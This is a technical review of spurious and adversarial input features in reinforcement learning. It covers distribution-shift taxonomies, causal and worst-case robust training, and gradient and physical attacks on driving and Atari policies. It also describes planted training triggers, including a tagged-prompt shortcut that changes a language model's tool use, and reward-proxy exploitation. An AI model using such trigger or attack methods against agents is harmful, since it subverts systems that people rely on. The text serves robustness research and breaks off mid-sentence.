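# Spurious and Adversarial Input Features in Reinforcement Learning: Detection, Defence and Distribution Shift

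## Misleading input features and distribution shift: the basic ideas

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a driving simulator or a web browser, and receives a numerical reward for what happens. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward later. Modern agents choose their actions with neural networks that read raw input such as camera images, sensor values or text. Much of this input is irrelevant to the task, and nothing in it marks which parts matter. An agent may come to depend on the brightness of the sky or on a tag in a line of text, and then fail when the sky or the tag changes. Someone who finds such a dependence can also use it to steer the agent.

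### The loop and its objective

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for testing trained agents, explains the process with a spaceship that has to land on a planet. At every step the environment is in some state, which covers everything true of the ship and its surroundings. The agent receives an observation, which gives the ship's position, angle and angular velocity, and whether its legs touch the ground. The observation may leave out part of the state, and a faulty sensor may get it wrong. The agent then fires the main engine or one of two side thrusters, or does nothing. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, for instance for landing at the target.

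Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the return from time *t* in its standard form:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here *R* is the reward at each later step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the next one counts about a third as much.

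The formula contains only rewards, so no term in it depends on which part of the observation the policy used to earn them. If the roads are busy whenever it is light, a policy that slows down for traffic and a policy that slows down for daylight earn the same return. Training therefore does not favour the policy that responds to traffic, and may even produce the one that responds to daylight. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey that deals mostly with classifiers, explains that a network trained to minimise its average error will favour a spurious attribute when that attribute is easier to learn. In its medical example, networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

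### Ignored, spurious, adversarial and planted features

An irrelevant feature does no harm if the policy ignores it. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that trains agents on one set of images and tests them on altered ones. In its driving task, a mild change of weather and lighting had little effect on agents trained with two methods, SRM and SVEA. The SRM return fell from about 92 to 90, and the SVEA return rose from about 90 to 98. (The training scores are approximate because they were read off printed learning curves.) But under the harshest weather setting, the SRM agents lost about half their return and the SVEA agents three quarters. So an agent can ignore a feature within one range of values but not outside it.

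A spurious feature is an irrelevant input feature that correlates with reward in training, so the policy may learn to use it. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built a driving task in which traffic was heavy by day and light by night during training, because people are more active in daylight. Brightness and traffic were correlated only because they shared a cause that the agent could not observe. They trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, and then tested it where this correlation no longer held. The policy scored 0.56, on a scale where its reward in training conditions was 1.00.

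*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, warns that an agent may not discover that a feature is misleading, even though it acts and sees the consequences, unlike a classifier that only studies a fixed set of examples. A recommender system may learn to pick items by their clickbait wording if the items that users clicked in training nearly always had such wording. The system tries out different items, but its environment does not separate the wording from their other features. An agent can also miss its mistake if it rarely visits the situations that would reveal it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) uses the example of an agent that lives among roosters and predicts sunrise from their crowing. If the agent seldom goes anywhere without roosters, the bad rule hardly hurts its performance in training.

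An adversarial perturbation is a change to an observation, optimised to make the policy act badly. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to trained policies, and *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) followed within months.

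Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played four Atari games. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, computes

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where *x* is the image, θ stands for the network's weights, and *J* is a loss that grows as the policy puts less weight on *y*, the action it currently favours. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises this loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut the agent's return by half or more. Ordinary 8-bit images have steps of about 0.004, so the change would vanish if someone saved the picture. In Pong, such a perturbation made the policy miss the ball. A variant that spent its whole budget on a few pixels drew a fake ball below the real one.

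A planted trigger differs from these cases because the attacker acts during training. Suppose someone with access to a driving simulator puts small blue stickers on some lamp posts and rewards the policy for braking hard whenever a sticker is in view. The trained policy drives normally until the attacker puts a sticker beside a motorway, and then it brakes hard when the sticker comes into view. The policy learns this response as it would learn a spurious feature, by picking up whatever went together with reward, but here a person chose the pairing and can trigger the response later.

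In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions with the help of web search and a Python interpreter. During training, they put a made-up source tag in front of every factual question but left the mathematics questions alone. When they later put the tag in front of grade-school mathematics problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent, so a check of the final answers would probably have missed the change. They were studying accidental shortcuts, and a needless search does little harm, but an attacker who can edit training data could use the same method.

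### Where a shift can enter

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it acts. The phrase covers so much that a claim of "robustness to distribution shift" can mean almost anything. Wibowo and colleagues make it more exact by splitting one step of the loop into factors, with *s* for the state, *o* for the observation, *a* for the action, *s′* for the next state and *r* for the reward:

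$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor has its own generating rule, and a shift occurs when at least one of these rules changes. At the start of an episode, the factor *p(s)* is the distribution of initial states. After that, each state follows from the previous step.

| Component | What it determines | A change of this kind in driving |
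|---|---|---|
| Initial state, $p(s_0)$ | The scene at the start | Training in sunshine, use in a town where it rains |
| Observation mechanism, $p(o \mid s)$ | How the scene becomes input | A camera that sits lower on the car |
| Policy implementation, $\pi_{\theta,I}(a \mid s,o)$ | How the trained network produces actions on actual hardware | Coarser rounding of the network's numbers on a cheaper chip |
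| Transition dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | What happens after an action | Ice on the road |
| Reward mechanism, $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | What the result earns | A new penalty for late arrival |

A distribution shift occurs when a rule of the environment changes, regardless of how the data look. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly produce new observations without causing a shift. If they start to move two cells per step, the transition dynamics have shifted. Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish three regimes by when the change occurs: between training and use, during ongoing interaction, or both.

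This scheme classifies shifts by where they arise, which may not be clear from the camera image. A darker picture may come from a drive that starts at dusk (initial state), from light that fades on the way (transition dynamics) or from a narrower lens opening (observation mechanism). The pixels could be identical in all three cases, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

Two changes can mask each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70 per cent of its episodes on the left and the rest on the right, and an accurate camera shows which side it is on. Later the proportions swap and the camera's image is mirrored. The agent now starts on the right 70 per cent of the time, and each time the camera shows "left". The share of "left" observations is still 0.7, although the distribution of starting positions and the camera have both changed. A method that only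 counts observations could not detect this, at least until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

### When the same pixels are wear, attack or both

The taxonomy sorts changes by where they enter the loop, not by intent. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the road in the CARLA driving simulator and varied their position and angle until the car left its lane or crashed. Some patterns worked both on a model that had learned from human drivers and on one trained by reinforcement learning. The lines look like tread marks, so it is hard to tell from an image whether they were meant to mislead the car. A follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), also compares them to construction markers.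 It reports that the controller responded to the lines partly as if they were a curb or barrier of the kind common in left turns, and so steered sharply left when it should have turned right.

Such a mark is a natural shift if a braking lorry leaves it, because nobody optimised it against the car. If someone searches for the worst angle and paints the same mark, it is both an attack and a distribution shift, because the training roads had no such line. A planted trigger can be an attack with hardly any shift, since the policy met the pattern many times in training.

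Gross and colleagues treat random sensor noise as a special type of adversarial attack because both expose the same sensitivity to particular inputs. That is reasonable for a testing tool, but an attack can be much stronger than noise of the same size. For a linear function with weights *w*, the sign method changes the output by ε times the sum of |*w*|. Random changes of plus or minus ε mostly cancel, and their typical effect is ε times the square root of the sum of *w*². If all the weights are about equally large, the attack is stronger by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs. The Atari policies of Huang and colleagues read four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which gives a factor of 168. Real networks are only roughly linear, so this figure is illustrative. Still, an agent that copes with random noise may have no protection against an optimised attack of the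 same size.

### Overcautious and exploitative policies

A misleading feature can make a policy too cautious in some situations and reckless in others. An overcautious policy gives up reward or refuses harmless tasks because it treats some feature as a sign of danger or relies too little on its observations in general. A car that has learned to link daylight with heavy traffic might drive too slowly on an empty road at noon and too fast on a crowded road at night.

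A defence can also make an agent too cautious. Ding and colleagues protected their agents by altering part of the training data. When they altered more than 80 per cent of it, performance fell in both the original and the shifted conditions. They attributed this to the policy becoming too conservative to succeed in either.

An exploitative policy earns reward through a feature that is a proxy for the task, without doing the task. Gross and colleagues describe a spaceship whose reward puts too much weight on landing fast, so the policy may learn to hit the ground at high speed. The reward is flawed in this example, but in other cases the reward is sound and training fails to separate the goal from its proxy. For example, one game agent had always found its coin at the end of the level during training, and it kept running there after researchers moved the coin.

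### Screening, and the question it raises

An obvious response to misleading features is feature-level screening, which means finding suspect parts of the input and removing, masking or flagging them, either in training or in use. For example, a developer might blank out the sky in a driving image or strip source tags from a prompt. A detector, a related tool, runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the input looks abnormal.

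Screening requires knowing which feature is at fault, but often the only evidence is a drop in performance. Wibowo and colleagues leave tracing such a drop to its source as an open problem. Even a correct diagnosis may not help a policy that has already been trained. If its network has learned to use brightness, blanking out the sky creates another input that did not occur in training, so the repair is itself a distribution shift.

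Removing a misleading feature also works only if the policy doesn't need that feature. Ding and colleagues built half of their eight tasks so that the misleading correlation ran between two parts of the state that both mattered, such as the positions of a door and its handle. On the door task, the Soft Actor-Critic policy fell from 1.00 to 0.08 when the correlation changed. Neither position could be removed, because the robot needs both to open the door. A penalty that pushed the network to use fewer inputs helped when the correlated feature was irrelevant to the task, but not when both parts were relevant.

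Their method swaps a randomly chosen part of the state for its value from another, otherwise similar moment, then uses a learned model to predict what would have followed. This breaks up accidental pairings during training without identifying which feature is spurious. On the daylight task, it raised the score under shifted conditions from 0.56 to 0.99. The swaps sometimes break real causal links too, and the researchers tested the method only on short lists of state variables, which are far simpler than camera images.

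Research on misleading features can have two goals, and achieving one may not achieve the other. The first is to detect when the input has changed or when a policy relies on something it should not. The second is to build an agent that keeps doing its task after the change. Does finding a bad feature make the agent robust, or does it only show that something is different? If it only serves as a warning, which defences work without anyone having to identify the feature?

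## Formal accounts of why an agent learns an irrelevant feature

Training raises a policy's average return, so it corrects the policy's reliance on a misleading feature only to the extent that this reliance lowers the average. The reduction in return can be very small or zero.

### Rare counterexamples

Take again a policy A that slows down for traffic and a policy B that slows down for daylight. Suppose the car trains on many levels, where a level is one configuration of the environment, such as a particular town at a particular hour. On most levels the two earn the same return. On a fraction *p* of levels, daylight and traffic come apart, and there A earns *D* more on average. The difference in expected return *J* is then

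$$J(A) - J(B) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p \cdot D = pD$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *D* = 0.8, the gap is 0.0008. If returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 140,000 episodes has a standard error as large as this gap. With *p* = 0, the gap is zero for any *D*, and more training data of the same kind cannot help. The policy the agent learns then depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the learning algorithm.

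Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalised this reasoning as a theorem. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for some proxy goal can do badly at the true goal there. The theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training produces a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this condition, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and so at most ε on average. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible and does not account for any tendency of the network to learn one solution rather than another.

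In their experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. After standard training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent the equivalent mistake with the dish. The same algorithm needed about ten times as many counterexamples for the corner as for the dish, so the share *p* alone does not predict what an agent will learn.

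Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developer can train on distinguishing levels once these have been found, and that the reward is correct on those levels. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance. Their proposed remedy, minimax regret training, uses an adversary to search for levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best possible return, so it also needs a way to produce such levels.

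### Correlations that the agent's own habits create

An agent's own policy can also create a misleading correlation, even when the environment contains ample counterexamples. As the agent settles on one way of doing its task, it visits fewer situations, and things that are unrelated in the environment begin to occur together in its experience. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

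The main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the left end and must reach the goal of the same colour at the right end. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location. It sees the signal only at the start, but it can remember past observations.

Early in training the agent wanders, and it reaches the green goal sometimes after a green signal and sometimes after a purple one. To predict the reward, it needs both its location and the signal. Then it discovers the shortest routes, going up at the start after green and down after purple. From then on, it is on the upper path only if the signal was green, so the network can infer the colour from the agent's location and stop using the remembered signal without losing any reward.

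The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. After a green signal, the agent now ended up on the lower path. It could have taken that path after green in the original maze, but the trained agent had stopped doing so. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, could no longer choose the correct goal.

The formal definition compares observing a situation with bringing it about. Let Φ(*s*) be the part of the state *s* that the policy uses, here the location. The notation do(Φ(*s*)) means setting that part to a given value by outside intervention, whatever the rest of the state may be. The policy π confounds the representation Φ if, for some state and action,

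$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by following its usual policy always gets +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

Suau and colleagues tested whether the networks had dropped the signal by changing only its colour in the agent's memory and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour change had a strong effect at the top right of the maze, close to the goals. Later in training, this effect disappeared, while the signal's influence at the starting position grew.

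In the previous example, the agent relied on location, a relevant feature, in place of another relevant feature. The same mechanism can make an agent rely on a feature with no bearing on the task. In another example, the agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal and can see a step counter. Once it always takes the same route, the counter determines where it is, so a policy that reads only the counter earns full reward. After a single slip, the counter would no longer match the agent's position. Suau and colleagues use this mechanism to explain earlier reports that game-playing agents responded to timers and background clouds.

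More varied experience helped in these tests, without anyone having to identify the feature at fault. PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done, and its return in the altered mazes rose and then fell as its policy settled on one route. DQN, which also replays stored experience from earlier policies, kept working in the altered mazes when it stored 100,000 steps but declined when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze with the ice. Random actions were not enough in a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door, and too many of them can change which policy is best.

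All of this evidence comes from three small grid worlds, and the researchers left open how strong the effect is in realistic settings. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), cites five earlier empirical studies as evidence of the effect. It examines whether agents learn more causal representations through the advantage function, which scores an action relative to the policy's average return from the same state.

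### A hidden common cause

In the daylight example of Ding and colleagues, the correlation comes from a hidden common cause, however the agent drives. They model this cause as a confounder *c*, drawn at each step from a distribution *P*ᶜ. Each part *i* of the next state depends on it:

$$s^i_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}^i_t(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t)$$

The reward depends only on the state and the action. The aim is to find a policy with the best worst-case return when *P*ᶜ can lie up to a distance σ from its training value.

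An older formulation, the robust Markov decision process, also optimises for the worst case, but it lets the transition probabilities vary within a distance σ, separately for each state and action. In practice, researchers often approximate it by adding independent noise to the state, which ignores the reason brightness and traffic vary together. A small σ does not include the busy road at night, and a σ large enough to include it also admits many changes that could never happen. A policy that guards against all of them becomes overcautious.

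Ding and colleagues proved that the difference can be large. They constructed problems with a two-valued confounder whose distribution may shift. If it may shift far enough, the older method's policy earns at least *T*/8 less than theirs in the worst case, where *T* is the number of steps, whatever σ the older method uses. Since a step earns at most 1, this is an eighth of the highest conceivable return. The proof does not establish how common such problems are.

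Their algorithm cannot vary the hidden cause directly, so it rewrites recorded experience by the swaps described earlier. The new value for part *i* of a state comes from the record *k* that maximises

$$\frac{(s^i_t - s^i_k)^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} (s^j_t - s^j_k)^2}$$

The rule favours a record that differs a lot in the chosen part and little in the others. Suppose the chosen part is brightness, and the current moment has brightness 0.9 and traffic 0.8. A record with brightness 0.1 and traffic 0.2 scores 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. Another with brightness 0.4 and traffic 0.7 scores 0.25/0.01, or 25, so it is selected. The rewritten state takes its brightness of 0.4 and keeps the current traffic of 0.8, which represents a busy road in dim light. The policy trains on a mixture of real and rewritten steps. A learned model predicts what follows a rewritten state. It contains a causal graph, which is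 a table of which inputs affect which outputs, and a penalty keeps the number of connections low.

The table gives average rewards after the correlation changed, where 1.00 is the unprotected agent's score in training conditions. The noise column covers training with Gaussian noise on the state. The adversary column covers ATLA, which trains the agent against a learned adversary that alters the state within a limit.

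| Task | Misleading link | Unprotected | Noise | Adversary | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | With an irrelevant part | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Car type | With an irrelevant part | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Lift | With an irrelevant part | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | With an irrelevant part | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour | Between two relevant parts | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
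| Crossing | Between two relevant parts | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Between two relevant parts | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Door | Between two relevant parts | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Training with noise did worse than no protection on several tasks, so robustness to small disturbances did not carry over to a broken correlation. Robustness to a broken correlation also did not fully carry over to noise. When the researchers added strong random noise to the lifting task, the rewriting method scored 0.44 and the unprotected agent 0.46. The learned model also mattered, since a version that altered states but kept the recorded outcomes scored only 0.41 on the behaviour task.

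The method does not need several training environments, but someone must supply the state as a list of separate, meaningful variables, and the model must predict correctly for combinations that the agent may never have met. If brightness and traffic were perfectly correlated in training, a model could use either one to predict the recorded rewards equally well. The penalty on connections would favour dropping one of them, but not necessarily brightness. The recorded data must therefore contain some exceptions to the correlation.

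### Equal errors across environments

When a developer has data from several environments, the changes between them can show which relationships are stable. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from the idea that a predictor built on a spurious feature will make more errors in some environments than in others. Their method adds a penalty for this unevenness. With $\mathcal{R}_e$ for the average loss in environment *e* and θ for the network's weights, it minimises

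$$\beta \,\mathrm{Var}(\{\mathcal{R}_1(\theta), \dots, \mathcal{R}_m(\theta)\}) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} \mathcal{R}_e(\theta)$$

In one experiment on this trade-off, the task is to tell low coloured digits from high ones, but some labels are wrong, so even perfect use of shape gives 25 per cent errors. Colour predicts the label with 20 per cent errors in one training environment and 10 per cent in another. If the error rate is the loss, the penalised loss for colour is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 plus 0.0025β, where 0.0025 is the variance of the two rates. For shape it is 0.5, with no variance. Colour therefore has the lower loss in ordinary training, where β = 0, and shape has the lower loss only when β exceeds 80. In the test environment the colours are reversed, and colour gives 90 per cent errors. There, an ordinarily trained network got 17.1 per cent right and one trained with the penalty got 68.7 per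 cent right.

The researchers also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, on simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. They added noise to the agent's normal readings and appended clean copies of one or two of them, multiplied by a scale factor of 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. An agent could easily come to rely on the copies because they carried no noise, but their relation to reward changed with the scale. The agent learned to predict its next three rewards as well as learning a policy. On the two tasks not used to choose settings, agents trained with the penalty outperformed ordinary ones over ten runs. The method is designed for this kind of shift, in which the test continues a change already present between the training environments.

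If there is only one environment, or if the scale is the same in all of them, the variance gives no information about the copied readings and the method reduces to ordinary training. The supporting theory requires much more variation. For a linear model, Krueger and colleagues proved that equal losses identify the true causes if the environments include three different interventions on every input variable. For the 28,224 pixel values that an Atari policy reads, meeting this sufficient condition would require about 85,000 interventions. They also assumed that the inputs include all causes of the target and that the amount of noise in the target stays the same.

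The method can pick the wrong feature when that last assumption fails. Let *X*₁ cause *Y* with strength *w*, and let *X*₂ be an effect of *Y* with strength *v*. For a predictor α*X*₁ + β*X*₂, where β is now an ordinary coefficient, the expected squared error is

$$(\alpha + w(\beta v - 1))^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta v - 1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta^2\sigma_2^2$$

The three σ² terms are the amounts of noise in *X*₁, *Y* and *X*₂. If only the noise in *X*₂ differs between environments, equal errors require β = 0, and the predictor correctly relies on the cause. If only the noise in *Y* differs, equal errors require β = 1/*v*. The best α is then 0, so the predictor ignores the cause and relies on the effect. This second case is a serious concern for reinforcement learning, because the randomness of the environment and the policy makes some situations harder to predict than others.

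Results were also weaker outside purpose-built tests. Krueger and colleagues tested the penalty on DomainBed, a suite of image tasks, and chose settings without looking at the test environment. Average accuracy on coloured digits was 52.1 per cent with the penalty and 52.0 per cent without it, and three other image collections showed no clear gain. The penalty is also sensitive to timing, because a large network can eventually memorise all its training data. Its losses are then near zero in every training environment, leaving no difference to penalise.

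### Causal methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods try to learn the causal structure and build the policy on it. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a small environment in which a variable *Z* correlates with reward but affects nothing. An ordinary agent, an agent that plans with a learned model and an agent that plans with a learned causal model all reached high reward in training. In the shifted tests the two non-causal agents did worse, and under the larger shift the one that planned with a non-causal model failed catastrophically. It had learned the false link both in its policy and in the model that generated its practice data. A learned model therefore offers no protection by itself. This fits a result from Ding and colleagues, in which removing the causal graph from their learned model reduced the score on the behaviour task from 1.02 to 0.51.

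The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an experiment in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The observation contains four core readings and eight spurious ones, which turn into noise at test time. The experimenters selected the four core readings and gave the causal agent only those. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of ignoring known spurious features, but does not address how to find them.

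*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) learns the graph from the agent's own experience. The robots it studies receive a goal along with the observation, and a hidden property such as an object's shape affects both. The learned graph filters the state and also serves as an input to the policy. After training on cubes, the robot lifted spheres in 94.6 per cent of trials. Soft Actor-Critic reached 23.8 per cent, but it struggles on these tasks anyway because rewards are rare. GRADER, an earlier causal method, is a fairer comparison and reached 88.9 per cent. DSAP's lead over GRADER was larger on a wiping task with a rougher table, at 96.9 against 81.6 per cent. When DSAP was given a deliberately wrong graph, its success at lifting spheres fell to 77.4 per cent.

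Wang and colleagues' proof that the data determine a unique graph assumes that the agent observes every state variable at all times. They say their main limitation is that the state must already be divided into separate factors. A camera image is not divided this way, so another system would first have to find the objects, and its errors would carry over into the graph.

Changing the training data can greatly reduce failures without a causal graph. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned from human demonstrations, rather than from reward, to take a book off a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally unless another book lies on top. The demonstrations linked a white background with the horizontal pull, and the robot often pulled that way even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributes to success or failure,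 and it identified the horizontal pulls in front of white as a cause of the failures. After the researchers used these estimates to rebalance the training set, success rose to 84 per cent. Rebalancing only reweights the recorded demonstrations, so it would not have helped if every demonstration had followed the misleading pattern.

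## Worst-case guarantees and why they produce overcautious agents

The causal methods above need either varied training data or a state already divided into meaningful parts, but worst-case defences need neither. The developer sets a limit on how far an observation may lie from the truth, then trains a policy to do well under the most harmful error within that limit. Such a policy resists manipulation of any feature within the limit, whether or not anyone has identified the feature. It may also give up a great deal of reward, because one way for an agent to avoid being misled by false observations is to ignore its observations altogether.

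### An adversary between the state and the agent

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced the framework that much of this work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds a set *B*(*s*) to the usual loop for every state *s*. The set contains the observations that an adversary may show the agent in that state, such as all images whose pixels differ from the true image by at most ε. At each step, the adversary ν picks an observation from *B*(*s*) and the agent acts on it. The environment still responds to the true state, just as a false satellite reading does not move the car. The worst-case value of a policy π from state *s* is

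$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)),\; \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)\right]$$

A stationary policy chooses its action using only the current observation. In an ordinary finite Markov decision process, some stationary policy is optimal from every state, and it never needs to randomise. Neither result holds once there is an adversary. The proof uses three states that the adversary can make look alike. A policy that always takes the same action cannot be deceived, but it earns 100 from some of these states and 0 from another. A policy that chooses its action by tossing a coin earns 50 from every state. No stationary policy does at least as well as both of these from every state, so none is optimal. If every episode starts in the same state, a best stationary policy for that start does exist, though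 it may have to randomise.

Memory can make an agent more robust. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the exact optimal policy for a small grid without a neural network. When an adversary reported a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap. A policy that also used past observations and actions was robust against the same adversary. Part of the weakness was therefore in the policy itself, and a smoother or more accurate network would not have removed it.

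### From a bound to a training objective

Let *J*(π) be the expected return with true observations and *J*(π^wc) the return under the worst adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* bounds the difference by how much the agent's behaviour can change within *B*(*s*). The measure of change is the total variation distance *D*_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in the original bound and replaced its maximum over states by an average:

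$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\right]$$

Here *d*^π is the distribution of states that the policy visits when there is no attack. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000 (the uncorrected formula gives 19,802). All returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no adversary can reduce the agent's return by more than 200. The bound is tighter than this only if the average distance is below 0.01. It can guide training, but it rarely gives a useful figure for an attacked agent's return.

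Smoothness regularisation turns the right-hand side into a penalty. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\right]$$

where the first term is the usual training loss and the weight λ sets how much robustness counts. Nobody can try every observation in *B*(*s*), so researchers either search for a bad one with gradients or calculate limits on the network's output that hold for the whole set. The details depend on the algorithm. If the network outputs a single steering angle, the penalty applies to changes in the angle. If it scores a list of actions, the penalty applies when a perturbation could lift another action above the favourite.

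A related method, Radial, penalises harmful changes in behaviour more than harmless ones. It calculates the training loss as if an adversary had made the policy as unlikely as possible to take better-than-average actions and as likely as possible to take worse-than-average ones.

Adversarial training works on the worst case directly, through

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\nu}\, J(\pi, \nu)$$

Early versions of adversarial training generated false observations with gradient attacks and mixed them into the training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, these attacks were usually too weak to produce a policy that withstood stronger ones. They proposed training the adversary too. When the policy is fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Their method, ATLA, alternates between training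 the adversary with the policy fixed and training the policy with the adversary fixed.

This alternation roughly doubles the experience that training requires. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this increase. Because the adversary gains whatever the agent loses, the method reverses the sign of the agent's estimate of future reward and uses the result as the adversary's estimate. It also penalises the adversary for straying from a reference distribution, such as a uniform choice within *B*(*s*), so the adversary can be anything from random noise to a true worst case.

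### What caution costs at a bridge

Caution can be the right response to poor observations. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. An agent that sees clearly may take the narrow bridge, but in fog the wide one may be the better choice. A penalty on changes of behaviour does not by itself lead the agent to the wide bridge, because the agent must also consider the later consequences of a misjudged step. The worst-case objective includes these consequences, but it treats the fog as always present and always as misleading as possible.

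A small example puts a price on that assumption. A bridge is open in 60 per cent of episodes. Crossing pays +10 if it is open and −10 if it is closed, while a detour always pays +4. A sign shows whether the bridge is open. An agent that trusts an accurate sign earns

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$$

If an adversary controls the sign and always shows the opposite, the same agent detours around open bridges and drives onto closed ones:

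$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -1.6$$

To find the best policy against this adversary, let *m* be the lower and *M* the higher of the agent's two probabilities of crossing, one for each reading of the sign. When the bridge is open, the adversary shows the reading that makes crossing less likely. When it is closed, the adversary shows the other one. The agent earns

$$0.6(4 + 6m) + 0.4(4 - 14M) = 4 + 3.6m - 5.6M$$

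Since *M* is at least as large as *m*, this is at most 4 − 2*m*. The maximum is 4, which the agent reaches only by never crossing, so the worst-case optimum is to detour in every episode. Always crossing would earn 2.

Always detouring gives a return of 4 per episode, 3.6 less than trusting an honest sign. If an adversary controls the sign in a fraction *q* of episodes, the expected return from trusting it is 7.6 − 9.2*q*, which equals 4 at *q* = 3.6/9.2, or about 0.39. Always detouring is therefore better only if more than about 39 per cent of episodes are under attack. No compromise between the two policies does better than both, because the expected return is linear in the crossing probabilities.

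The weight in a robust objective can express the same fraction. Suppose training maximises the ordinary return minus λ times the gap to the worst case:

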